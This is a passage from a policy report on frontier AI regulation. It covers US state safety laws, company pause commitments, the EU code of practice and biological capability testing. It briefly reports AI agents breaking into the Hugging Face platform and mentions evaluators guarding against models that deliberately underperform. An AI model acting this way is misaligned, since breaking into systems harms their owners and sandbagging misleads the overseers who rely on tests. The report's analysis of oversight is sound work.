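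The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology associations argued that the $1 million penalty was excessive for what might be a paperwork error, and asked for 60 days to correct mistakes. They also objected to the revenue test because small companies can build dangerous models, citing the Chinese developer DeepSeek.

### What New York and Illinois added

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, before California finished its own law. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on 19 December and signed an amended version on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amendment brought the act much closer to California's law. It adopted the same $500 million revenue test and cut the maximum penalties by 90 percent, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, as Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*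 explains. Andrews reports in *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill* that the changes followed pressure from the technology industry.

New York's law, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, is stricter than California's in several ways. The amended text requires a framework to describe its subjects "in detail" and gives developers 72 hours to report an incident. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will be in charge, and large developers must pay its running costs. A large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement naming its owners and contacts, so it can avoid the scheme only by keeping its frontier models out of New York.

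Illinois followed with SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026. Its framework requirements and penalties closely resemble New York's, but it is the first US law to require independent audits of large AI developers. According to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026), from 1 January 2028 a large developer must hire an outside auditor every year to check whether it has substantially complied with the law. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer can't make payment depend on the result. The auditor must see unredacted documents and report any material deviations. The developer then has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report.

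*Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (Dougherty, 2026) reports that TechNet, an industry group, objected that the Illinois bill would require auditors to make "highly subjective determinations" without national standards. OpenAI and Anthropic supported the bill. Caitlin Niedermeyer of OpenAI told Illinois senators that matching state laws could create "a de facto national direction of travel". *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2026) describes all three states' laws as using "the same core regulatory template". Lawmakers estimate that the three states make up about 40 percent of the American AI market.

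### Did company frameworks lead to the laws?

California's legislators said in the statute that they were building on company practice. One of its opening findings is that major developers had "already voluntarily established" the use and publication of frameworks as an industry best practice. They legislated because, according to the same finding, some developers' reporting was still inconsistent or insufficient. New York's amended act repeats the passage almost word for word.

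Supporters made the same connection while the bill was before the legislature. Encode AI (2025), an advocacy group that co-sponsored SB 53, said the bill "codifies voluntary commitments" by Meta, Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and others. Adam Billen of Encode told legislators that many companies had already publicly committed to basic safety testing and transparency, according to a CalMatters hearing transcript. Anthropic wrote in its letter of support that the bill would "formalize practices" that it and many other developers already followed.

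These groups had reasons to present the bill that way. A sponsor can win votes by showing that a bill requires little of companies, and a company with an elaborate framework benefits if its rivals must write one too. The bill's author, Senator Scott Wiener, emphasised a different origin. *Senator Wiener's Landmark AI Bill Awaits Newsom's Decision*, published by his office, says the bill "enacts recommendations" of an expert working group that Newsom had convened. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) named three inspirations for the bill: the working group's report, the EU's AI Act, and SB 1047, an earlier Wiener bill that Newsom vetoed in 2024.

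Senator Scott Wiener announced another bill, SB 294, in September 2023, the same month that Anthropic published its policy. The bill would have required AI companies to practise "responsible scaling" by testing their most advanced models and telling the state how they planned to respond to any risks, according to his office's *Senator Wiener Introduces Safety Framework in Artificial Intelligence Legislation*. The shared phrase suggests that Wiener and Anthropic were drawing on the same proposal. Some companies may also have written frameworks partly because they expected legislation, in which case the influence ran both ways.

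The working group's report, however, also took existing company frameworks as a starting point. In a passage on whistleblowers that the committee quoted, the group observed that a company could legally release a model without following its own safety policy. SB 53 closed that gap for large developers. The report's other recommendations, such as incident reporting and whistleblower protection, match none of METR's nine elements.

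SB 1047 would have prohibited the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, required outside audits and created a state board to oversee developers. Newsom vetoed it, calling for rules based on "empirical evidence and science". SB 53 required much less, and the legislature weakened it further. In July 2025 the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection had added yearly audits of whether developers followed their own protocols, starting in 2030 to give the young auditing industry time to grow. By September the legislature had removed the audits and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million.

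The records suggest that company frameworks supplied much of the law's structure and made it easier to pass, because legislators could point to companies that already had them. The working group supplied most of the rest. California's influence on New York is easier to establish. Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* notes that Newsom presented SB 53 as a blueprint for other states. New York then copied the law's findings, definitions and list of ten subjects nearly verbatim.

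### Companies as authors of their own rules

The main objection to voluntary commitments, that companies write their own rules, also applies to these laws. Scott Wisor of the Secure AI Project, who helped shape the Illinois bill, made this point about its audits. If a framework commits a company to "A, B, C, and D", an auditor can confirm that the company did all four even if its model is still too risky to release.

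Penalizing companies for breaking their frameworks can make the frameworks worse. The attorney general can enforce a precise promise more easily than a promise to apply "appropriate" safeguards, so a cautious lawyer would advise a company to choose the vaguer wording. SB 53 also lets companies rewrite their promises, as long as they publish the new framework and their reasons. The law was already in force when Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause.

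Verification is another weakness. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) points out that California has no systematic way to check whether companies comply. The attorney general must rely on press reports, whistleblowers and suspicion. The advocacy group also quotes Newsom's own view that the bill "does a little, not enough."

Defenders can reply with Wildeford's case for testing rules before imposing them, since nobody yet knows the right threshold for biological risk. Anthropic also argued that without the law, competition would give developers growing incentives to cut back their safety and disclosure programmes. Under SB 53, a company can still weaken its framework, but it can't do so quietly or abandon frameworks. This improves on the Seoul commitments, which eight signers could leave unfulfilled without penalty.

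The reply is more convincing for disclosure than for safety. Under the four-part test, publishing a framework now counts as regulation for large developers in California, because the act is definite, anyone can check it, failure can bring a fine, and a company can't opt out. Following the framework meets the test less well, because the company decides how definite its commitments are and outsiders see little of what happens inside. The Illinois audits should improve the checking from 2028, but they will not settle whether a company's thresholds are low enough, and none of the three states has made anyone responsible for deciding that.

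In September 2026, Senator Scott Wiener, Alex Bores of New York and Daniel Didech of Illinois, who wrote the three laws, called on leading companies to slow the development of more powerful models until safety research catches up. *Lawmakers Behind State AI Safety Laws Call For Industry-Wide AI Safety Pact*, from Wiener's office, describes an agreement among the companies, with independent verification. The pact would be another voluntary commitment, proposed three years after Anthropic's first policy by legislators who had already turned company frameworks into law.

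## The promise to halt development if safeguards fall short

The most demanding promise in a safety framework is to stop work on a model, or keep it off the market, until the safeguards are good enough. A company that keeps this promise may fall months behind its rivals. OpenAI and Anthropic have both loosened their promises since 2025, but Anthropic delayed a training run in November 2026 though no rule required it to.

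### What the companies promised

In its first Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023, Anthropic wrote that its safety levels implicitly required it to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its progress outpaced its safety procedures (quoted in PC Gamer). OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, published that December, used a risk score with four levels. OpenAI could release a model only if the risk with safeguards in place was "medium" or lower, and could develop it further only if the risk was "high" or lower.

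The companies that signed the Seoul commitments in May 2024 made a similar promise for extreme cases. They agreed "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they could not keep its risks below the thresholds they had set.

METR compared twelve frameworks in December 2025. Nine had conditions for stopping a deployment and eight for halting development, but only six had both. Amazon, Naver and xAI had conditions only for deployment, and Magic and Nvidia only for development. Cohere had neither, although it had signed the Seoul commitments.

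A promise that covers only deployment is much easier to keep than a promise to halt development, because the developer can still finish training the model and use it for its own research. Thieves can also still steal the weights. Meta went further in its framework, promising to "stop development" if a model reached the company's critical risk threshold and Meta could not reduce the risk.

### OpenAI's exception for careless rivals

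When OpenAI rewrote its framework in April 2025, it kept the rule against releasing a "High" model without sufficient safeguards but added an exception. OpenAI may lower its requirements if another developer releases a model with High or Critical capabilities and without comparable safeguards. It must first confirm that this has happened and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change publicly and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

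OpenAI reasoned that a careless release by another developer raises the risk to everyone and limits what OpenAI's own safeguards can achieve. Gary Marcus, a longtime critic of the company, replied at the time that competition influenced its decisions more than safety did. The last condition is also weaker than it sounds, because if a rival has almost no safeguards, OpenAI could stay more protective with very few.

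### Anthropic's 2026 revision

Until February 2026, Anthropic's commitment did not depend on what its rivals did. Its change log describes the 2024 version of the policy as maintaining a commitment "not to train or deploy models unless we have implemented adequate safeguards". The third version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates the company's own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry. The recommendations call for a strong argument that a model's risks are contained, but Anthropic wrote that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

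It did keep some narrower promises to delay. They apply to "highly capable" models, which for now means models that could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 rate, into one. Under the February text, what Anthropic must do depends on its competitors:

- If Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will delay development and deployment as needed to contain catastrophic risk, for as long as it believes it has a significant lead.
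- If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has contained the risk, it will delay until its own precautions are at least as good.
- If a close competitor has weak safeguards, neither promise applies.

A single careless rival is therefore enough to release Anthropic from both promises. Anthropic has since published four more versions, the latest of which took effect in July 2026.

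Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons for the revision when announcing it. The first was that its thresholds had proved ambiguous. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the tests did not show that it was high either. Laboratory trials took so long that more powerful models were available by the time they finished. The second reason was that the US government had shown little interest in safety rules. The third was that one company might be unable to provide the strongest safeguards alone. Anthropic cited a RAND report's assessment that the highest level of security for model weights is "currently not possible".

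Anthropic argued that if careful developers paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the world could end up less safe. According to Semafor, an Anthropic executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outside observers concluded that Anthropic had broken its commitments. Some dismissed all safety commitments by AI companies as worthless. Mowshowitz asked why anyone else should make this promise if Anthropic could not. Defenders pointed out that Anthropic had always been free to revise the policy and had warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. Critics answered that most readers had taken the promise as unconditional.

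The old promise had some effect while it lasted. Anthropic says it built better filters against chemical and biological misuse to comply with the policy, and it activated the stricter safeguards in May 2025. A threat to delay a launch can push a company to finish its safeguards in time, so the absence of a pause doesn't show that the promise had no effect. But it worked while the safeguards were feasible, and Anthropic withdrew it before reaching the levels at which it expected safeguards to become very hard to achieve.

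### Why a company is unlikely to pause alone

A simple game with invented numbers shows the problem. Two companies, A and B, are competing for a market worth $10 billion, and neither has adequate safeguards for its next model. If both pause or both continue, they split the market equally. If only one continues, it gets $8 billion and the other gets $2 billion. Pausing costs a company $1 billion. Each company that continues raises the expected losses of A and B by $2 billion each, because an accident could cause a public backlash against the whole industry.

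| Payoffs in $ billions | B pauses | B continues |
|---|---|---|
| A pauses | A: 4, B: 4 | A: −1, B: 6 |
| A continues | A: 6, B: −1 | A: 1, B: 1 |

If A expects B to pause, A earns 6 by continuing and 4 by pausing. If A expects B to continue, A earns 1 by continuing and loses 1 by pausing. A is better off continuing in either case, and so is B. Both therefore continue and earn 1 each, although each would have earned 4 if both had paused.

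The result depends on how dangerous the companies think their models are. Let *d* be the expected loss that each careless company imposes on itself and on its rival (2 in the table). Both companies prefer a joint pause to a race when 4 > 5 − 2*d*, or *d* > 0.5. Pausing while the rival continues is better than racing only when 1 − *d* > 5 − 2*d*, or *d* > 4. Between 0.5 and 4, both companies want a joint pause but neither will pause first. Ambiguous test results make this worse, because a company that can't tell whether *d* is 1 or 5 has a commercial reason to assume it is 1.

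A company may still stop development on its own if it suddenly sees a much larger risk. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the company had to pause its model training after its agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). A safety framework is supposed to trigger a pause before an accident, but this one came afterward.

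The companies could escape the dilemma if each promised to pause when the other did, but each would need to know that the other had really stopped. Anthropic has said that a pause would require the participation of the leading developers and a credible way to show that they had slowed down, according to Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*. In July 2026, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which describes "intense competitive pressure" against slowing down unilaterally. They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the technical and governance tools for a coordinated slowdown.

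In the example, a penalty of more than $2 billion for continuing without adequate safeguards would also make pausing the better choice, whatever the other company did. California's maximum fine of $1 million per violation is far too small to have this effect.

### Anthropic's delay in November 2026

On 30 November 2026, eleven days after Anthropic's shares began trading, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Anthropic had decided that its next generation of models needed better alignment and weight protection than it then had. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the decision and that the company would extend the delay if it was not satisfied by January. Anthropic also paused the general release of new frontier models, as Eadicicco (2026) reports in *Anthropic is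 pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*.

This looks like the kind of pause the old policy required, and it is evidence against the simplest reading of the table. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reports that the company also moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work and was moving more than 100 others.

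Anthropic's shares closed up 15.9 percent that day, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). The delay may not explain the rise, since Nolan also reports rumours over the preceding weekend that Anthropic had made a breakthrough in defeating encryption. Investors had also just bought $81 billion of shares in the company's stock-market listing, nine months after it withdrew the promise to pause. Neither breaking the promise nor briefly acting in its spirit seems to have much reduced investors' demand for the shares.

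Anthropic postponed one training run but continued its research, and the effect on the pace of AI development was probably small. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated that the postponement would delay dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. Lifland (2026), who explains the estimate in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, thinks it is slightly too low.

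The same group expected more from another measure Amodei announced, a trial in which Anthropic will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on improving later ones. If Anthropic continued this practice while AI was taking over AI research, it would delay the full automation of that research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) used the group's model and found that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. Researchers would lose little during the wait because they could keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse.

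These estimates measure lost time, but Anthropic's stated purpose was to improve security and alignment. Six weeks could be worthwhile if the company uses them to make its weights much harder to steal. But outsiders can't easily check whether it does, or how much it has given up. A commenter on *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) suggested that Anthropic might have just finished training other models and be using the time to refine them, as it would have done anyway. Another replied that an employee would probably expose such a deception. In September, Steven Adler, the former OpenAI researcher, had criticized temporary slowdowns more generally, telling Fortune (2026) that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing" instead of ad hoc decisions.

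### Whether anyone requires a halt

None of the three state laws on frontier AI requires a halt. California can enforce a company's own promise to halt, but only if the promise is in the framework that SB 53 covers. Anthropic addresses its legal duties in its Frontier Compliance Framework, which is separate from its Responsible Scaling Policy, so a promise made only in the policy may not be enforceable under SB 53. The US government has held back particular releases, but case by case rather than under a general rule about safeguards.

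Customers benefit from getting a better model sooner, so they have little reason to demand a halt, and no major buyer appears to have made one a condition of purchase. Employees may have more influence. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) reports that other companies become much more interested in a safety practice when job candidates turn them down because of it. This is a chief executive's account of his own company's recruiting, and it is easier to believe for practices that put a rival at little disadvantage than for a pause that could make it lose the lead.

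Amodei still considers stopping AI development "infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. Lifland and the AI Futures Project would instead pause AI research as soon as possible and use the time to seek a deal with China. Both sides agree that the government should be able to block both the release and the internal training of models that pose an unacceptable risk. Because this power would apply to every US developer, it would remove much of the disadvantage of pausing alone. Lifland warns that officials would face contested judgement calls, because nobody can yet measure these risks well, but prefers this to leaving the decision to the companies.

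The closest existing rule is in the European Union's code of practice, whose signers agree to go ahead with a model only if they judge its systemic risks acceptable.

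## The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI

The European Union's code of practice is voluntary and describes one way to comply with the AI Act. Companies that don't sign it must still follow the Act, which has been in force since August 2024 and applies to any company that puts a general-purpose AI model on the European market, wherever it has its headquarters.

### The legal duties and the voluntary route

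A general-purpose model, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, can perform many different tasks. Its maker must adopt a copyright policy, publish a summary of the training material, and document certain information for regulators and for businesses that build on the model, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). These duties come from Article 53 of the AI Act.

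Article 55 adds duties for models with "systemic risk", which the Act ties to capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Developers must evaluate these models, assess and reduce the risk of large-scale harm, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. The Act presumes a model has such capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations, a tenth of the threshold in California's law. The experts who drafted the code's safety chapter assumed that only about 5 to 15 companies would have these extra duties, but warned that hundreds of models could pass the threshold within a few years.

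The Act doesn't specify how a company should do all this, for instance how hard it must try in testing to make a model reveal dangerous knowledge. The code provides that detail in three chapters, on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The code is voluntary because the Act lets companies comply by another adequate method. According to the European Commission, the EU's executive, the code creates no obligations beyond those in the Act.

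Signers can use the code to show that they comply with the Act, and the Commission concentrates on checking whether they follow the code. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* that signers could also expect smaller fines.

A company that doesn't sign the code must report its own measures to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models, and explain why they are sufficient. The Commission's *General FAQ* suggests a "gap analysis" that compares the company's measures with those in the code, so even a company that rejects the code may have to measure itself against it. The FAQ also says that non-signers may receive more requests for information and for access to their models.

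Signers can withdraw at any time or leave out a chapter, but they then have to prove compliance some other way. Under the four-part test, a company can easily opt out of the code, though it then faces closer supervision, but it can avoid the underlying duties only by staying off the European market.

### Who wrote the code and who signed it

Drafting of the code began in July 2024, two months after the Seoul summit. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind already had safety frameworks by then. The AI Office appointed thirteen independent experts to lead the work, and more than 1,400 people took part, from industry, universities, civil society, copyright holders and national governments. The experts held three rounds of consultation, with over 1,600 written submissions and 40 workshops. The Commission published the code on 10 July 2025. The Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member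 states, then confirmed that the code was an adequate way to show compliance.

The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 companies that have signed in full. They include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI, and smaller European firms such as Aleph Alpha and Pleias. Google signed despite warning that the AI Act and the code could slow AI development in Europe.

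xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. It considered the transparency and copyright rules harmful, as Outlook Business (2025) reported, and must show that it meets those duties by other means. Meta refused to sign any chapter, saying that the code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act. DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot, three leading Chinese developers, are also missing from the list.

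### From a risk tier to a model report

The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces the safety chapter's ten commitments. The central one covers how a company decides whether a model's risks are acceptable. Every signer with a systemic-risk model must examine four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons or accidents; loss of human control; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation of people's beliefs or behaviour.

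Measure 4.1 requires the company to define risk tiers for each of the four risks, based on what a model can do. The tiers must be measurable, and the model must not yet have reached at least one of them. In a hypothetical test for biological weapons risk, a company could give novices a set of laboratory tasks and compare those who use the model with those who use only a search engine. The model would reach the first tier if its users' completion rate was 30 percentage points higher than the search engine group's, and the second if it was 60 points higher.

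The company writes these tiers into its safety framework, along with the safeguards each one requires. It must also estimate when it will have a model that exceeds the highest tier any of its models has reached. It must apply the tiers with a safety margin for errors such as weak elicitation. If the testers in the example think their results might understate the model's ability by 10 points, the company could treat any score of 20 or more as reaching the first tier.

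The company then runs the evaluation. Its testers must be at least as good at drawing out the model's abilities as the people who might misuse it, and must guard against a model that deliberately underperforms. They should test the model with the tools it will have in normal use and, where appropriate, test a version with few or no safeguards. The code gives 20 business days as an appropriate minimum for most evaluations.

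Independent outside evaluators must also test the model. A company can skip this step if the model is no riskier than one that already counts as safe, or if it searched early and found nobody qualified. A public call that stays open for 20 business days can serve as the search. A company that finds nobody must account for the extra uncertainty when it judges the risk.

Under Measure 4.2, the company may go ahead with developing, selling or using the model only if it has judged the risks acceptable. If they aren't, it must hold back, restrict or withdraw the model as necessary, add safeguards and assess the risks again.

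The company must send the AI Office a report by the time the model goes on sale, explaining why it considers the risks acceptable and what would change that judgement. The report describes the test methods and results and includes at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. The company may redact the report only where national security law requires it. A company acting in good faith can deliver the full report up to 15 business days late if it sends an interim one first. It must normally update the reports on its most capable models every six months.

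Much of this would be familiar to a company that already had a safety framework. The table compares the code with the twelve frameworks METR reviewed in December 2025.

| Subject | In company frameworks | In the code |
|---|---|---|
| Thresholds | Nine of twelve set them | Measurable tiers for all four risks |
| Elicitation | Seven of twelve cover it | At least as good as the relevant attackers' |
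| Stopping | Nine have conditions for stopping deployment, eight for halting development | No development, sale or use unless the company judges the risks acceptable |
| Outside evaluation | Some companies state intentions to involve third parties | Required, with two exceptions |
| Forecasts | Not among METR's nine common elements | Estimated dates for passing the next tier |
| Reporting | System cards, whose contents the company chooses | A detailed report to the regulator |

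System cards and model reports differ most in who reads them. A system card goes to the public, which can't demand more information, while a model report goes to a regulator that can ask for further samples and question the reasoning. The public may learn less than the regulator, because signers have to publish only summaries, and only where this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks.

The code still lets each company decide where its tiers begin and how much risk it will accept, so two signers could test equally capable models and reach opposite decisions. In June 2025 the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative (2025), a research group, brought together experts from government, industry, universities and civil society to work towards common tiers. The experts favoured numerical tiers that link a dangerous ability to its expected harm, as in nuclear safety and aviation, but concluded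 that a complete standard would need more work.

### What the AI Office can enforce

The duties for new models began on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them for another year. During that year it treated signers who hadn't yet carried out every commitment as acting in good faith. Models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

Since 2 August 2026 the AI Office has been able to demand information, evaluate models, require companies to reduce risks and fine them up to 3 percent of their worldwide annual turnover. It can also have a model restricted, withdrawn or recalled. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* ranks these among the most far-reaching powers any government has claimed over frontier AI.

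*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets out how some of the European Commission's powers work. The Commission can demand access to a model's weights, source code and hosting infrastructure, and this access can go beyond what the company's own employees have. It can make the company switch off logs that would reveal what the evaluators are doing. In an emergency, it can keep a model off the market before opening formal proceedings if there is initial evidence of a breach and a risk of serious damage. Before imposing a fine, it must send the company its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a reply.

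The possible fines are large enough to influence a company's decision about testing. In the earlier invented example, thorough testing cost $20 million. A company with a turnover of $20 billion could face a European fine of up to $600 million, so even a 4 percent chance of paying the maximum would make the tests worthwhile. However, the fine is for breaching the Act, so the Commission can't punish a company just for departing from the code if it met its legal duties in another way.

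So far the AI Office has mostly asked questions. The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* says it prefers to start with "technical compliance dialogues" with companies and to use formal powers only if needed. On 24 August 2026 the office sent its first formal requests for information. Mätzler, whose firm represents model makers in Europe, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the office expected companies to have signed the code or to be complying with its three chapters in another way. Mätzler adds that companies with systemic-risk models received extra questions about Article 55.

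The office has also opened channels for whistleblowers and for businesses that build on other companies' models, and appointed Alessandro Abate, an Oxford computer scientist, as lead scientific adviser. In October the office gained guidance on one of the code's vaguer parts, the commitment on who inside a company must manage systemic risk. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) interprets this commitment and turns it into a detailed checklist.

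Staffing may limit how much the office can verify. Its evaluation unit had 36 people when enforcement began (Stan, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, 2026). The drafters of the safety chapter had wanted 100 in the AI Office's safety unit. Brando Benifei, who helped steer the Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face break-in from a company blog post (高, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, Yicai, 2026).

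#### What the Digital Omnibus changed

The Digital Omnibus, a July 2026 amendment to the AI Act, postponed the rules for high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring, until December 2027 or August 2028. It did not postpone the duties for general-purpose models, which the Commission began to enforce on schedule.

The Omnibus did remove the Commission's power to approve a code through a formal legal act. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) explains that codes have "limited legal effect" and give no presumption of conformity, so the regulator need not assume that a company following one is complying with the law. Companies can still rely on a code that the AI Office and the AI Board have found adequate. The amendment also widened the AI Office's authority over AI systems built on general-purpose models and called for the Commission to give the office enough permanent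 technical staff.

### How European standards could replace the code

A harmonised standard would give companies stronger legal protection than the code does. European standards bodies write these standards at the Commission's request, and the Commission can then cite them in the EU's Official Journal. A company that follows a cited standard is presumed to meet the legal duties the standard covers. Under the AI Act, companies can rely on the code until such a standard is available. If a standard covered only some duties, such as running evaluations, companies could still use the code for the rest.

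Harmonised standards would also help non-signers such as Meta, which could gain the presumption of conformity by following a standard without accepting the code. But the standards bodies would have to agree on how to measure dangerous abilities while the methods are still changing, which is the same problem the Oxford group faced.

The standards for high-risk systems are late, which is one reason the EU gave for postponing the rules for those systems. For general-purpose models, the Commission still directs companies to the code, which ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) describes as the "default" way to demonstrate compliance. The AI Office must review the code at least every two years, and signers can choose whether to sign an updated version.

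### Does the code change conduct outside Europe?

Companies often apply EU rules worldwide because one procedure is cheaper than several, a pattern the legal scholar Anu Bradford named the Brussels effect. The effect should be fairly strong for evaluations, because a developer that sells the same model in Paris and New York has little reason to test it twice. Americans therefore also benefit when the European assessment reveals a danger. The effect should be weaker for safeguards and release dates, which are easier to vary by country, and a developer can launch outside the EU first.

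One framework document could plausibly cover both the EU code and California's SB 53. METR (2025) published a template in November that draws mainly on the code's safety chapter, and also on SB 53 and company frameworks. METR cautioned that the template might not fully comply with either set of rules, and did not believe it would reduce risks to acceptable levels. The template makes a shared document easier to write, but it is not evidence that any signer has adopted one. A company such as Anthropic, which keeps its legal duties in a separate compliance framework, could also satisfy both regulators without making its main safety policy stricter.

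There are some signs that the code has influenced what companies test for. Google DeepMind added a threshold for harmful manipulation to its framework in September 2025, two months after the code made this one of the four risks signatories must assess. The timing is consistent with European influence, but Google had already studied manipulation and may have added the threshold anyway. An effect on Chinese developers is harder to find. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025), which compares the code with company policies, lists frameworks for five Western developers but none for DeepSeek, Z.ai or Alibaba Cloud.

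Legislators in California and Illinois have drawn on European rules too, but the US government has been much less receptive. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's technology chief, has promised to keep seeking an international agreement on AI security despite Washington's opposition, as Uuk reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (2026).

### Regulation by another name, or a diluted code

According to Bertuzzi, the US administration accused the Commission of forcing American companies to sign the code. The charge is partly right, because a company that refuses can expect more questions and may have to explain each difference between its practices and the code. But most of the pressure comes from the AI Act, which would bind the company even without a code. Companies would then have to guess what the regulator considered adequate.

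Meta's complaint that the code goes beyond the Act is more specific. The Act doesn't mention risk tiers, forecasts of future capabilities or random samples of test results. The Commission answers that these are ways to meet existing duties, and that a company may propose others. That answer will be convincing only if the AI Office accepts an approach quite different from the code's.

Others worry that industry had too much influence. IAPP's *European Commission receives final version of general-purpose AI code of practice* quotes Virkkunen promoting the final text to companies by saying, "Co-designed by AI stakeholders, the Code is aligned with their needs". The European Commission's *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) had 16 commitments on systemic risk, and the final version had ten. The lower number alone is weak evidence that the code was diluted, because the drafters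 could have merged commitments without dropping what they required.

The exceptions are a better reason for concern. A model that was on the market before the code appeared can count as a "safe reference model" for a given risk without going through the code's risk assessment, as long as the company knows the model well and has no reasonable grounds to think its risks unacceptable. The company can then skip outside evaluation of that risk for a new model that is no more capable or dangerous. This avoids pointless testing of small updates, but it relies on the company's own judgement of both models.

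The code's definitions also give companies some influence over how strict it is. "Best practice" means the methods that makers of systemic-risk models accept as best at the time. The code holds evaluations to a higher standard, the "state of the art", which includes research that goes beyond common practice. It does not prescribe specific tests for biological or cyber capabilities, so its protection depends on how good the available tests are.

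## Tests for biological and cyber capabilities

In 2023 the companies promised the White House they would test their models before release, but they didn't agree on a method. By September 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic were running several of the same biology and hacking tests, and buying others from the same specialist firms. No law required these particular tests, and the two companies still run and score them differently.

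### How developers test for biological risk

The cheapest way to test a model's biological capabilities is to ask it questions. The Virology Capabilities Test, which the nonprofit SecureBio developed with the Center for AI Safety, asks about laboratory experiments that have gone wrong, sometimes with an image. OpenAI uses a version with 322 questions, in which a model gets credit only if it picks every true statement from a list and no false ones. The 36 virologists who took the test averaged 22.1 percent. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 reports a score of 58 percent, and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports 56 percent for Astra. These scores show that both models can diagnose failed experiments on paper better than the average virologist tested, but the test doesn't measure whether a novice could use the diagnosis in a laboratory.

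Longer tasks come somewhat closer to what an attacker would need. In two that Anthropic uses, the model must plan the whole process of acquiring a pathogen. Mythos 5.1 scored 0.81 and 0.87 out of 1, above the 0.80 that Anthropic considers notable. Anthropic and OpenAI also use tests from Dyno Therapeutics, a biotechnology firm, to see whether a model could help experts design something new. In one of them, the model predicts how well different versions of a virus shell used in gene therapy will assemble. Astra's predictions had a correlation of 0.53 with the laboratory results, below OpenAI's provisional warning level of 0.60.

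Other tests rely on expert judgement. Anthropic asks specialists to develop a catastrophic scenario with the model's help and rate that help from 0 (no better than a textbook or web search) to 4 (comparable to a world-leading expert). The biologists gave Mythos 5.1 a median of 2, the score for saving an expert meaningful time. Two of the chemists compared it to a knowledgeable specialist, but a third gave it 0. With panels this small, the result can depend on which experts take part.

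An uplift trial directly measures how much a model helps people do a task. Researchers give the same task to one group with the model and another with only ordinary tools, then compare how many in each group succeed. These trials are slow and expensive, and Anthropic may skip them for models that don't advance the frontier. OpenAI relied partly on earlier laboratory trials when it concluded that Astra needs strong biological safeguards, and it acknowledged that new trials might change that conclusion.

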